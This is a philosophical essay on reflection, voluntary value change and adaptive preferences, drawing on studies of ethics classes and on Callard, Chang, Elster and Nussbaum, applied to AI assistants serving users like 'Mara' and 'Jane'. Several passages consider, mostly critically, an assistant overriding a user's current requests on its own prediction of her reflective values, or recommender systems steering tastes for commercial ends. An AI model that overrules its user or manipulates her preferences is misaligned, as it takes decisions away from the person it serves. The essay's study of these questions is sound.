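Studies of ethics professors suggest that reflecting on one's values may change behaviour very little. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, from answering students' emails to staying in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors were much more likely than others to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often. Sneddon (2020) reviewed this research and concluded that it offered no evidence that the reflection involved in an ethics education affects behaviour.

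*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a controlled study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels against eating meat, and the other half read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group discussed its topic for 50 minutes and could watch a related video outside class. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

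In the meat-ethics group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. About a week after the class, 43% of the meat-ethics group agreed in a questionnaire that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect on purchases, while his two co-authors had expected one, so the result is harder to dismiss as what they all hoped to find. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, meat purchases showed no sign of rising again during the two months of data.

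But it is unclear how much of this was due to reflection. Vegetarians led all the meat-ethics discussions, and some told students what they ate, so students may have been following their example. Students may also have been reacting to the video, which included footage from factory farms. The researchers couldn't fully randomise the groups, and they hadn't registered their analysis of the receipts in advance because they didn't know which analyses the data would allow. A second measure, based on $10 food vouchers, showed no effect, though few students used the vouchers.

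A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), dealt with some of these problems. All 730 students read and discussed the same article, their instructors had a variety of diets, and only half the students saw a film about factory farming. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film had no detectable effect on this. Among 113 students with receipts, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, and the drop may have been larger among those who saw the film. Purchases stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students, but these students weren't taking the classes, so they may have differed in other ways.

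Schwitzgebel and colleagues hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more, but the pandemic interrupted data collection. They describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues that did follow students for a year. After a class on the climate and health effects of meat, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level.

These studies show that a short class can change what some people buy, at least for a few weeks. They don't isolate the effect of reflection, because Rachels's article also informs students about how farms treat animals. A cleaner test would give both groups the same facts and only one group the argument. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected reflection to push people in one direction. On a more contested topic, a class might lead some students to eat more of a food and others to eat less of it, and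 these changes would offset each other in the average.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, has similar strengths and limits. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In *America in One Room*, held in 2019, more than 500 registered voters discussed five issues over a long weekend, while a control group only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many divisive proposals. For example, the share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country before applying to live there fell from roughly four in five to two in five.

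The participants learned facts and met their opponents as well as reflecting, and in earlier British polls the people who learned more tended to change their views more. The organisers also chose the issues and approved the briefing papers. List, Fishkin and others found that deliberation can make people more likely to see an issue along the same underlying dimension, even if they still disagree about the best option. In Dietrich and List's terms, the discussion may have changed which properties of the policies motivated the participants.

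### Predicting reflection or helping with it

An AI system could use these ideas to predict what Mara would conclude and act on the prediction, or it could use them to help her think, then wait for her to decide.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system, acting for humanity as a whole, should predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act where these wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B only requires correcting for his false belief. Predicting what he would want after years of moral reflection is much harder.

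Yudkowsky anticipated some of the difficulties. He used "spread" for uncertainty about what a person would conclude, "muddle" for conflict among the person's wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person now. A system could hold back when any of these was large. In Mara's case, the three inconsistent claims might produce a lot of spread, so a cautious system would leave her shopping alone. The method therefore works best when reflection has one likely result. But the system still has to decide which ways of reflecting to simulate before it can tell whether their results agree.

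If an assistant acts on its prediction of what someone would value after reflection, its mistakes will be hard to detect. Suppose it is 80% sure that a month of thought would turn Mara against meat, so it stops ordering any. If she never does that thinking, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. After a month without meat, she may also have lost her taste for it, so her satisfaction wouldn't confirm the prediction. The assistant can't rely on her past behaviour to separate her values from her errors either. Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, showed that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones that fit the same behaviour, such as that a person consistently chooses what she wants least.

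If the assistant helps Mara reflect, she can correct it. It may expect her to give up pork, and she may tell it that she cares about how pigs live but not about whether people eat them. At worst, waiting a month means she eats some dinners she later regrets. Prediction makes more sense when nobody can ask her. If she were unconscious in hospital and doctors had to choose a treatment, an informed guess about what she would want on reflection would be better than ignoring her values or acting on a careless remark she once made.

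The two approaches also differ in consent. Mara may be willing to let an assistant act on its best guess about her considered views, just as she might give a friend authority over her affairs. But she hasn't given permission just because she would agree after reflection. Without her permission, an assistant that replaces her order with lentils is overruling her, even if it is right about what she would conclude.

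The assistant still influences her when it helps her think, because her conclusion may depend on where it begins. If it begins with her dog, she may give up pork, but if it begins with her grandmother's Sunday roast, she may decide she has been sentimental about dogs. Meat purchases fell noticeably after the Riverside classes, which lasted less than an hour. An assistant that asked millions of people the same opening question could change many diets without saying anything false.

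Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that AI should act as a "Socratic assistant", which asks people questions and points out gaps in their reasoning instead of telling them what is right. This leaves more of the reasoning to Mara, but the choice of questions can still steer her. To reduce this influence, the assistant could show her all three claims together and ask which one she is least sure of. It could also return to them on another day in a different order, and give her the best objection to her conclusion. If she reached the same conclusion each time, the assistant would have better evidence that it didn't depend on how the conversation had started.

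She may also prefer not to discuss pigs at all. An assistant that keeps raising the subject until she changes her mind isn't really leaving the decision to her. In most everyday matters, an assistant should offer to help her think, but otherwise it should act on her current preferences, even inconsistent ones.

Even if she does reflect and concludes that she shouldn't eat pork, she may still want it. The philosophy professors who condemned meat but ate it about as often as their colleagues may have been in the same position. Another conversation about pigs probably wouldn't help, because she already accepts the argument. To stop wanting pork, she may have to change how she cooks, where she eats and whom she eats with.

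## Voluntary value change

In the case where Mara still wants bacon after reflecting, she already cares about pigs, and only her appetite has to change. When she joins the community instead, she doesn't yet care about animals the way its members do, but she would like to. If she tries to acquire that concern by living as they do, she is attempting voluntary value change.

Her assistant will keep ordering beef if it serves the preferences she has now. Serving the preferences she hopes to have means assuming, of her attempt to change, that it will and should succeed.

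### Why people can't just decide to care

Suppose someone offered Mara £10,000 to care about stamp collecting by midnight. She could pretend to care, but she probably couldn't make herself care in time. People generally come to value things by finding something worthwhile in them, and the offer only gives her a reason to *want* to care about stamps. She could, however, choose to go to a stamp club every week for a year, and she might then begin to see what the other members enjoy.

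Blaise Pascal gave the best-known advice of this kind in his *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670. He argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a believer stands to gain eternal happiness and risks little. He then imagined a reader who accepts the argument but still can't believe. Pascal told him that belief would follow in time if he copied people who had started in the same position, by taking holy water, having masses said and otherwise acting as believers do.

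Values can grow in the same way. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose book *Aspiration* (2018) is about how people come to value new things, described some of the ways they do this in an interview with Richard Marshall. People take classes, look for mentors to copy and companions to compete with, and repeat an exercise until they get it right, without knowing what "right" is. They pretend, sometimes even to themselves, to enjoy work they don't enjoy. They also have to resist things that are easier to like, such as television and naps.

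Mara's community could change her in several ways. She would cook without meat every day, so it would stop being a chore. Her new friends would talk about particular pigs they had known, and she might start to notice differences between animals that used to look alike to her. Her friends' approval when she showed concern might encourage her to keep showing it before she felt much of it. But after a year she could be excellent at vegetarian cooking and still not care about pigs.

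Living where nobody serves meat also changed her in the history where her local shop stopped selling it, and some of the same pressures act on her in both cases. But she chose the community knowing roughly how it might change her, and she can leave if she doesn't like the result.

### The reason Jane doesn't have yet

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would turn down any shortcut that left her unable to appreciate it. She doesn't love music yet, though. She promises herself chocolate for sitting through symphonies and can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out of the class.

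It is hard to say what Jane's reason for listening is:

1. To act rationally, a person needs a reason that she can appreciate now.
2. The best reason for learning to love music is what is good about music.
3. Someone who doesn't yet love music can't fully appreciate what is good about it.

If Jane listens for the sake of her grade, she is serving a value she already has, just as Brad is. If she listens because of what is good about music, she seems to be acting on a reason she can't yet grasp. Paul's argument about parenthood raises a similar problem, but Jane's problem would remain even if someone could tell her exactly how much she would enjoy Brahms.

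Callard concludes that acquiring a value is more like learning than like deciding. She rejects the view that our values come entirely from other people and events, because many people remember working hard to form what matters most to them. She also rejects the view that we simply decide to acquire our values, because we would have to understand them beforehand. Callard says that when she was on her way to becoming a philosopher, she didn't know well enough what a philosopher was to decide to be one, and she already was one by the time she knew.

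Callard calls someone who is trying to acquire a new value an aspirant. In her view, aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which are incomplete versions of reasons they hope to grasp later. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she stresses that the aspirant knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. A proleptic reason has two "faces". For Jane, who is learning to appreciate music, the proximate face appeals to the person she is now. Callard's examples, quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018), include admiring her classmates and thinking that people will like her more. The distal face is what is good about music, which Jane will understand only if she succeeds. If she tries to explain it now, Callard says, her words will sound a little hollow.

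Callard denies that Jane has two separate reasons for taking the class, music and a good grade, as someone might go to the shop for both milk and exercise. It would be odd for someone who already fully loved music to take a beginners' class, even if she also wanted a good grade. Jane is embarrassed by how much grades matter to her, and she is trying to become someone who doesn't need them.

This puts Callard at odds with internalism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she already wants. An internalist could add Jane's embarrassment to the list of her present desires. Callard replies that the embarrassment is an attempt to *acquire* a desire, which a list of present desires can't capture, just as a list of an arrow's positions can't capture its movement.

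### Are ordinary reasons enough?

Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his head, got him outdoors and gave him a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as the sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had enough reason to run at each stage, though those reasons changed and grew in number. He thinks the same could be true of Jane.

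He also points out that ordinary reasons often combine in ways that we can't explain by adding them up. A good tennis player wants to win and wants a hard match. If she only wanted to win, she could play children, and if she only wanted difficulty, she could tie her shoelaces together. Nobody thinks she needs a special kind of reason to look for a strong opponent she might beat. It is also not unusual for people to understand their goals only partly. Someone can intentionally argue with a friend without seeing the jealousy behind it, so Jane can intentionally take the class without being able to explain what is good about music.

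Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, raises a related objection. Callard says aspirants begin with a partial grasp of the value they pursue, but he thinks she then treats them as having none. He imagines a Jane who once heard a piece that moved or baffled her, or who noticed that her friends seemed to get more from music than she did. She takes the class to find out what she is missing. This is a good reason that she already has, and it needn't puzzle her.

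Wolfson thinks Callard actually describes a different Jane, who takes almost no pleasure in music but believes she ought to appreciate it and feels guilty that she doesn't. Her dissatisfaction with herself is strong enough to explain why she takes the class, even if her interest in music is weak. Wolfson accepts that people do behave like this. He has done it himself, and has sometimes realised partway through that he didn't care about the subject.

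Callard's best reply is that Jane's present desires don't determine what would count as success. Katsafanas, by contrast, knew what a clear head and an afternoon outdoors were like before he enjoyed running. If Jane enrols hoping for something soothing and ends up loving a piece that disturbs her, she will say she was wrong about what she was looking for, not that the class failed. Callard allows that the new desire may grow out of an old one, but she thinks it can express what the old desire was aimed at without being a means of satisfying it.

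A critic can answer that people often want things under a vague description. Jane already wants to hear whatever other people hear in the music, much as a diner can want whatever the chef chooses. This seems right, and her desire is enough to make taking the class rational without a new kind of reason. It also explains why she can reasonably continue through a bad month. What she felt at a concert in March is still evidence in November that music has something to offer her, even if she can't feel it that week.

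But Callard's description of the goal is accurate even if her theory of reasons is wrong. Jane is correcting her idea of what she wants by listening to the music and learning from people who know more about it. An assistant can ask her what she is aspiring to and get a useful answer, but it can't infer from that answer what she will value if she succeeds, because she doesn't know either.

### Commitment as a source of reasons

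Ruth Chang has a different explanation of how someone can rationally take on a value that her existing reasons don't require. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, starts with a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, which are both delicious in very different ways. Neither is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, because if they were, a little whipped cream on the pie would make it better than the sorbet, and it need not. She says that such options are "on a par". If we write > for "better than" and ∥ for "on a par with", then

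pie with cream > pie, although pie ∥ sorbet and pie with cream ∥ sorbet.

These three claims would be inconsistent if ∥ meant "equally good". Chang thinks many hard choices, such as choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, have this structure.

Jane has one free evening a week and can't choose between a music class and a drawing class. Each appeals to her in a different way, and a small discount on the drawing class wouldn't settle the choice. Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts about the options or from what a person already wants, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When the given reasons are on a par, Jane can commit herself to some feature of the music class, such as the close attention it demands, and so create a reason to choose music that she didn't have before.

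The choice can also change who she is. Chang gives the example of a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone. The decision may change her before she treats any patients there. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) applies the idea to romantic love. A promise creates a reason because there is already a rule that people should keep promises. Chang thinks committing to a partner creates reasons without any such rule.

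Chang argues that commitments can create reasons only under certain constraints, in answer to the worry that people could justify anything by choosing it. Deciding to jump off a cliff, for example, gives nobody a reason to jump, because the given reasons are clearly against it and leave nothing for the will to settle. It is harder to explain how the will could create reasons at all. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that such powers seem mysterious and argues that appeals to existing norms, interests or values don't adequately explain them.

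Even if Chang is right, her account explains only why Jane can rationally stay with music when drawing would have been just as sensible. Committing to music won't make Jane enjoy a symphony, and she has to see some value in the music class before she can commit to it. She still needs the months of listening that Callard describes.

On Chang's view, Jane's will created her reason to attend, so perhaps she can cancel that reason whenever she is bored. A defender could reply that being bored doesn't withdraw a commitment, just as being annoyed with a partner doesn't end a marriage. That is plausible, but then someone who wants to help Jane has to tell whether she is only bored or has withdrawn her commitment.

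### Decisions too big for the usual standard

Edna Ullmann-Margalit was more doubtful that people can make such decisions rationally. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or for the largest scales in the universe. The smallest decisions don't call for weighing options. For example, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Decisions at the other extreme will change the person who makes them.

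Ullmann-Margalit calls it "opting" when someone knowingly makes a transforming decision that they can't reverse, and the life they turned down stays on their mind. *Opting*, an early summary of the idea, contrasts this with converting and drifting. Converts may take up or abandon a religion or a political movement. People who drift make small choices one after another, and may see only afterwards that these added up to a big one.

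One of Ullmann-Margalit's cases is a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He approved of his new preferences once he had them, though he had not wanted to acquire them. She asks who should judge whether he chose correctly, and on whose behalf. As with Mara's choice about having a child, the ordinary standard doesn't specify which preferences to use.

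Taking an evening class isn't a big decision in her sense, since Jane can drop it after three weeks. Jane would be making a big decision if she sold her flat and gave up a secure job to train as a cellist. Callard would reply that people rarely make even the biggest decisions all at once. As Thomason (2019) explains in a review of Callard's book, prospective parents spend years imagining parenthood and watching other people's children, and deciding to go ahead is one step in a longer process. Wolfson agrees that such trial experiences exist but points out that a babysitter, unlike a parent, can go home afterwards.

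Both points seem right, and they suggest treating the stages of Mara's plan differently. She can learn a lot about the community by eating there on Fridays and staying for a month. Those visits can inform a decision to give up her home and move in for good, but they can't settle whether that decision should rest on her current preferences or the ones she would have after moving. Taking small steps reduces the risk. *Second-Order Decisions*, a 1999 paper by Ullmann-Margalit and Cass Sunstein, discusses this strategy. But people can also drift into a major change through small steps, so an assistant that helps Mara take them should point out when the next one will be hard to undo.

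### Self-control and ambition

People pursuing a new value can look much like people pursuing an old one, because both practise, make plans and resist temptation. They differ in how well they already understand what they are working towards.

| | Example | Does the person already grasp the value? | What is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Mara, who cares about pigs, tries not to eat bacon | Yes | Acting on it |
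| Ambition | Brad works for a good grade | Yes | Getting what he wants |
| Aspiration | Jane tries to appreciate music | Only partly | Coming to understand the value and feel its pull |

Callard defines ambition as pursuing a large change whose value the person already fully understands, such as making a million dollars. Someone who joins a gym only to protect her health isn't aspiring to love exercise, though she may come to love it. Pascal's reader begins with something like ambition, since he already wants eternal happiness. If attending mass works, he will come to love God for reasons that have little to do with the wager. Callard accepts that ambition can turn into aspiration, for example when someone discovers how much she has to learn about her chosen career, and that aspiration can turn into ambition once the person understands the value but hasn't yet achieved it.

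An assistant can often tell which case it is dealing with by asking whether the person would take a shortcut. Brad would take the grade without doing the listening, but Jane would refuse it. Mara would probably welcome a pill that took away her taste for bacon.

Voluntary value change is broader than aspiration as Callard defines it. She thinks nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiring means learning a value and a gangster's life has none to learn. But a person can set out to become as ruthless as the gangsters he admires. Thomason also worries that Callard's restriction makes the idea of value too moralistic. She mentions Lemmy Kilmister, who wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and thinks someone could explain what is good about that. An AI assistant can help a band pursue that goal without settling which values are real, and it can refuse to help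 the would-be gangster because of what he would do to other people.

### The easy song every time

Jane's music app has to choose something for her to hear tonight. Say that an evening of pop songs is worth 7 to her and an evening of string quartets is worth 3, and that each evening of quartets makes the next one worth 0.1 more. An app that serves her current preferences will play pop, and because she never hears quartets, it will play pop tomorrow as well. Over *n* evenings the totals are

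pop: 7*n*

quartets: 3*n* + 0.1 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

These are equal when *n* is 81, so an app that planned more than 81 evenings ahead would choose quartets. Over 100 evenings, quartets would be worth 795 and pop 700.

Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, though. If brass band music also starts at 3 but gains 0.12 each time, its total over 100 evenings is 894, so an app that plans ahead should turn Jane into a lover of brass bands, even though she has never shown any interest in them. To do better, the app needs the information that she is *trying* to appreciate quartets, which her listening history doesn't contain.

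In *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen proposed that designers of recommender systems should listen to what users say they want as well as watch what they do, so that recommendations could help people live the lives they want to lead. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user whose impulses sometimes override her considered preferences. They showed that a platform can increase the time she spends on it while making her worse off by those preferences. But this user already has considered preferences and struggles with self-control, so the model fits Mara and the bacon better than Jane and the quartets.

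A 2022 experiment by Yu Liang and Willemsen on nudging and music exploration comes closer to Jane's situation. People picked an unfamiliar genre and used a tool to explore it in four sessions over six weeks. Their favourite tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to that genre. This is modest evidence that a system can help people develop a taste they have chosen for themselves. But six weeks is short, and people who choose to explore a genre might have moved towards it without the tool.

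Suppose the app does ask, and Jane says that she wants to love string quartets. The app could now treat her as if she already did and play nothing else, but that would be right only if she is right about what she wants to become. Thomason notes that people face a lot of social pressure to have some aspirations and not others. She imagines wondering whether she really wants to be a healthy person who desires kale and not doughnuts, or only wants to look like one. She also thinks it is hard to tell trying from pretending, even in oneself. Someone at a yoga class may not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself that she does. If Jane can't tell whether she is trying or pretending, the app can't tell from the fact that she finished a playlist.

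Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant respects a person's values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. But Jane hasn't yet acquired the value that would justify overriding a request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that the assistant should let values grow and change, including by choice, without manipulating or restricting them. This suggests helping Jane try to acquire the value, since she already wants to try, without assuming anything about how the attempt will turn out.

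### Lapses, advance instructions and quitting

Suppose Jane comes home tired one evening and asks for pop. The assistant should play it, because it is her evening and one night of pop does no harm. But it shouldn't conclude that she has lost interest in quartets and drop them from next week's suggestions, as a system that learned only from her choices would tend to do.

An assistant can also make lapses less likely. Wolfson thinks that when Jane's enthusiasm fades, her most plausible course is to remind herself why she took the class, and that a supportive teacher would guide her in manageable steps. An assistant could keep a note of what she said after the concert that first moved her and show it to her when she wants it. It could also suggest one short movement instead of a whole quartet. Promising her chocolate may get her through an evening, but it seems a poor main strategy, because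 if the reward is all that keeps her listening, she may have no interest in the music to build on.

People sometimes try to prevent their own lapses, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. If Mara, who cares about pigs, tells her AI assistant not to order bacon even if she asks for it at midnight, it has a fairly good case for refusing until morning. She knows what bacon is like, and her instruction is based on a value she still holds.

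Jane's case is weaker. In September she might tell the app to play no pop until Christmas. By November she is tired of quartets, but she has also heard forty of them and knows much more about them than when she made the rule. Her request for pop may be a lapse, or it may reflect something she has learned. The app would do better to treat the rule as permission to remind her, or to ask "Are you sure?" once, than as permission to refuse. Any such rule should have an end date, and she should be able to cancel it during the day, when she isn't tired.

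Eventually Jane may want to stop altogether. Wolfson allows that an aspirant can give music a good try and learn that she isn't very interested in it, even if she still believes it is valuable. An assistant committed to the value she was pursuing would have to count this as a failure, but one helping her try could count it as a legitimate outcome.

The assistant shouldn't press Jane to continue on the grounds that she doesn't yet fully grasp what is good about music and so can't know that it isn't for her. Callard's account could be used to argue this, but the argument would work equally well after ten quartets or ten thousand, and a cult could use it on anyone who wants to leave. Jane could instead decide at the start how long a fair trial would be, say twelve weeks, and the assistant would not extend it. At the end, it could ask her what she has noticed in the music as well as whether she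 enjoyed it. If she then says she is finished, it should stop bringing up quartets.

Leaving is harder for Mara, because her home and most of her friends may by then be in the community. She could find that she never came to care about pigs and stay anyway because she has nowhere else to go. Her assistant can do more about this before she moves in than afterwards. It could suggest that she rent out her flat instead of selling it, and remind her to call her old friends, including the ones who eat meat.

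## Legitimate and illegitimate value change

If Mara stays in the community and comes to care about animals, most people would see nothing wrong with how her values changed, but they would object if the community had changed them by keeping her awake for three nights and drugging her tea. Ammann gives a similar pair of examples. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members.

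There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so any objection to what happened to Elsa must be to the process. Ammann calls a value change legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, even if it governs badly. Judging a change by its result is difficult because the change also alters the standards the person would use to judge it. But legitimacy isn't all that matters, because a legitimate process can still make someone's values worse. For example, someone could read widely, think freely and end up despising foreigners.

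Elsa's cult is more effective than real ones. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended Unification Church workshops in London in 1979 and found that about nine in ten didn't join. Most disputed cases are less dramatic than Elsa's. People get used to what they can have, change without noticing, or respond to influences they only partly chose.

### The fox and the grapes

The standard account of adaptive preferences comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares that they are sour. Elster used the story to question the form of utilitarianism that says we should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. Suppose the grapes were worth 10 to the fox when he first saw them and are worth nothing to him now. Fencing them off at first would have made him worse off by 10. By the same accounting,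 fencing them off now does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't get them.

The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, so an assistant that served his informed preferences would bring him the grapes. Another fox might accept that the grapes are sweet but no longer want anything sweet. This second fox is a problem for the informed-preference approach, because no fact about grapes would correct his preference.

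The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people often adjust their desires to what seems possible, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well they live. He cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Although widows were generally worse off than widowers, only about 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about 48% of widowers. The survey measured opinions about health rather than desires, but low expectations could affect both.

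Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses two women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti knew the abuse was bad but saw it as part of being a woman who depended on a man, not as a violation of her rights. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and didn't protest that women there earned less than men for heavier work. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. For example, a preference to put up with abuse shouldn't count in the same way as a preference to protect one's body. She bases policy instead on a list of capabilities, such as bodily integrity, that everyone should have.

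### Adapting on purpose

People also change their wants deliberately. A pianist who injures her hand might teach herself to love conducting. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can increase a person's autonomy, whereas the fox's preference changes without his awareness. Both the fox and the pianist start by believing that something is out of reach, so Elster needs to explain how they differ.

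Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work of how adaptive preferences differ from those formed by deliberate character planning, and rejects all three. Elster sometimes describes adaptation as purely causal, but character planning has causes too. He also describes it as unconscious, but people form most preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food, and this doesn't usually threaten their autonomy. Finally, he suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn replies that a drive alone can motivate character planning, as when a person who is always hungry deliberately teaches herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more.

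Colburn's own explanation relies on what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while she doesn't know about it. The fox can't tell himself that he dislikes the grapes only because he can't reach them and still sincerely think them sour. The pianist can say that she took up conducting because she can no longer play, and still love conducting just as much. Colburn also borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. If the manager told people why they wanted ice cream, they would either find another reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

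An assistant could use this idea in the history where Mara's local shop stopped selling meat. It could point out that she lost interest in meat soon afterwards, and ask what she thinks of that. She might realise that she would like some beef, or say that she has come to prefer beans.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Ordinary upbringing seems to support Bruckner. Praise can make a child generous partly because she doesn't recognise it as training, and few people would call her generosity defective when she is thirty. Colburn could answer that by then she has her own reasons to be generous, but Elsa may also have good reasons for loving jazz by now. If a preference survives when the person learns where it came from, that is evidence that she can endorse it today, but it doesn't show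 that she acquired it in an acceptable way.

### Is the label disrespectful?

Many critics think calling someone's preference adaptive is disrespectful, because it implies that outsiders know what she wants better than she does. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected to Western writers who treated women in other cultures as "dupes of patriarchy". She described women in a Sufi community in Delhi who found veiling uncomfortable and knew that seclusion limited their education, but also valued the standing these practices gave them. They understood their situation and were making the best bargain they could. Jayamma may have been doing the same. If she thought protest was pointless, her silence doesn't show that she preferred to earn less than men, and she would presumably have accepted equal pay if offered it.

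This objection is right about many cases, and an AI system that treated poor people's preferences as defective would be intolerable. But some people do stop wanting what they can't have, and a system that took all their preferences as final would give the least to those who had learned to expect little.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for career advice, but only about clerical jobs, because everyone told her as a child that women can't be engineers. The assistant could show her both clerical and engineering jobs, with the pay and entry requirements, and accept her choice. Showing her only clerical jobs would repeat the restriction she grew up with, while signing her up for an engineering course would overrule her. Offering both treats the narrow range of options as the problem, not her judgment. In a 2011 book on adaptive preferences, Serene Khader similarly argues that development workers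 should deliberate with the people they are trying to help, because those people can still make choices of their own.

### Drift and manipulation

Drift can happen even when people have plenty of options. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" from left to right that some people make as they grow older. Pettigrew also describes someone who values independence but joins the police, knowing that recruits usually absorb their colleagues' values. The recruit gradually becomes more conformist. Because the recruit chose the job and could foresee the change, the case lies between drift and voluntary value change.

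Preference drift is often harmless. If someone slowly comes to prefer quiet holidays, nobody has wronged her. But a preference isn't better just because it came later, and other people can steer the drift in a direction that suits them.

Manipulation is one way of doing this. Franklin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's account, under which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The cinema's hidden pictures clearly count. An accurate but horrifying photograph of a smoker's lung is harder to classify because it both informs and frightens people.

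Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, has changed in a way that Ammann considers neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is going to concerts and reading books about it. Nobody used force, and Finley enjoys the music. But Finley never set out to like jazz, the company chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and the app may be hard to put down. The system could also produce this effect without anyone at the company intending it, so a definition of manipulation that required intent would miss some of the influence that matters.

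### Later endorsement

The simplest proposal is that a change is legitimate if the person is glad of it afterwards. This test works well when the person regrets the change. Suppose an app's notifications turn a man who bets once a year into someone who bets every night. If he is later appalled by this, we have good reason to object to what the app did.

Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test among their proposed constraints on AI systems. They write it as

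D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happens up to time *T*, including how the person's preferences change, and θ<sub>*T*</sub> is her preferences at the end. D<sub>refl</sub> is high if, judging by those final preferences, she would rather have had some readily available alternative. ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers are willing to accept.

The test fails when the influence itself produced the approval, as with Paul's vampires. Elsa would probably report no dissatisfaction. Pettigrew imagines being firmly against adopting a child until the government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad of what the government did even after it reveals its methods. So it isn't enough to tell people how they were influenced before asking whether they approve. Kanwal and Tran require limits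 on manipulation in addition to this test.

One could improve the test by asking about the method separately from the result. If a drunk driver puts a woman in hospital and she marries her nurse, she can be glad of the marriage and still want the driver punished. Pettigrew's adoptive parent could likewise love the child and still think the government had no right to interfere. But a sufficiently thorough manipulator could also change people's opinions of the method.

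### Earlier endorsement

Asking what the person would have accepted beforehand avoids this problem. Before she joined the cult, Elsa would have refused the drugs, and Pettigrew would have refused the government's help in becoming a parent.

However, people's earlier selves would also reject some good changes. A man who grew up believing that women shouldn't vote might have been horrified to learn that a friend would later talk him out of it. If his earlier self had a veto, nobody could legitimately persuade him that he was wrong. Pettigrew notes that the test would also count against many people who become parents, because they did not previously endorse the preferences that parenthood gave them.

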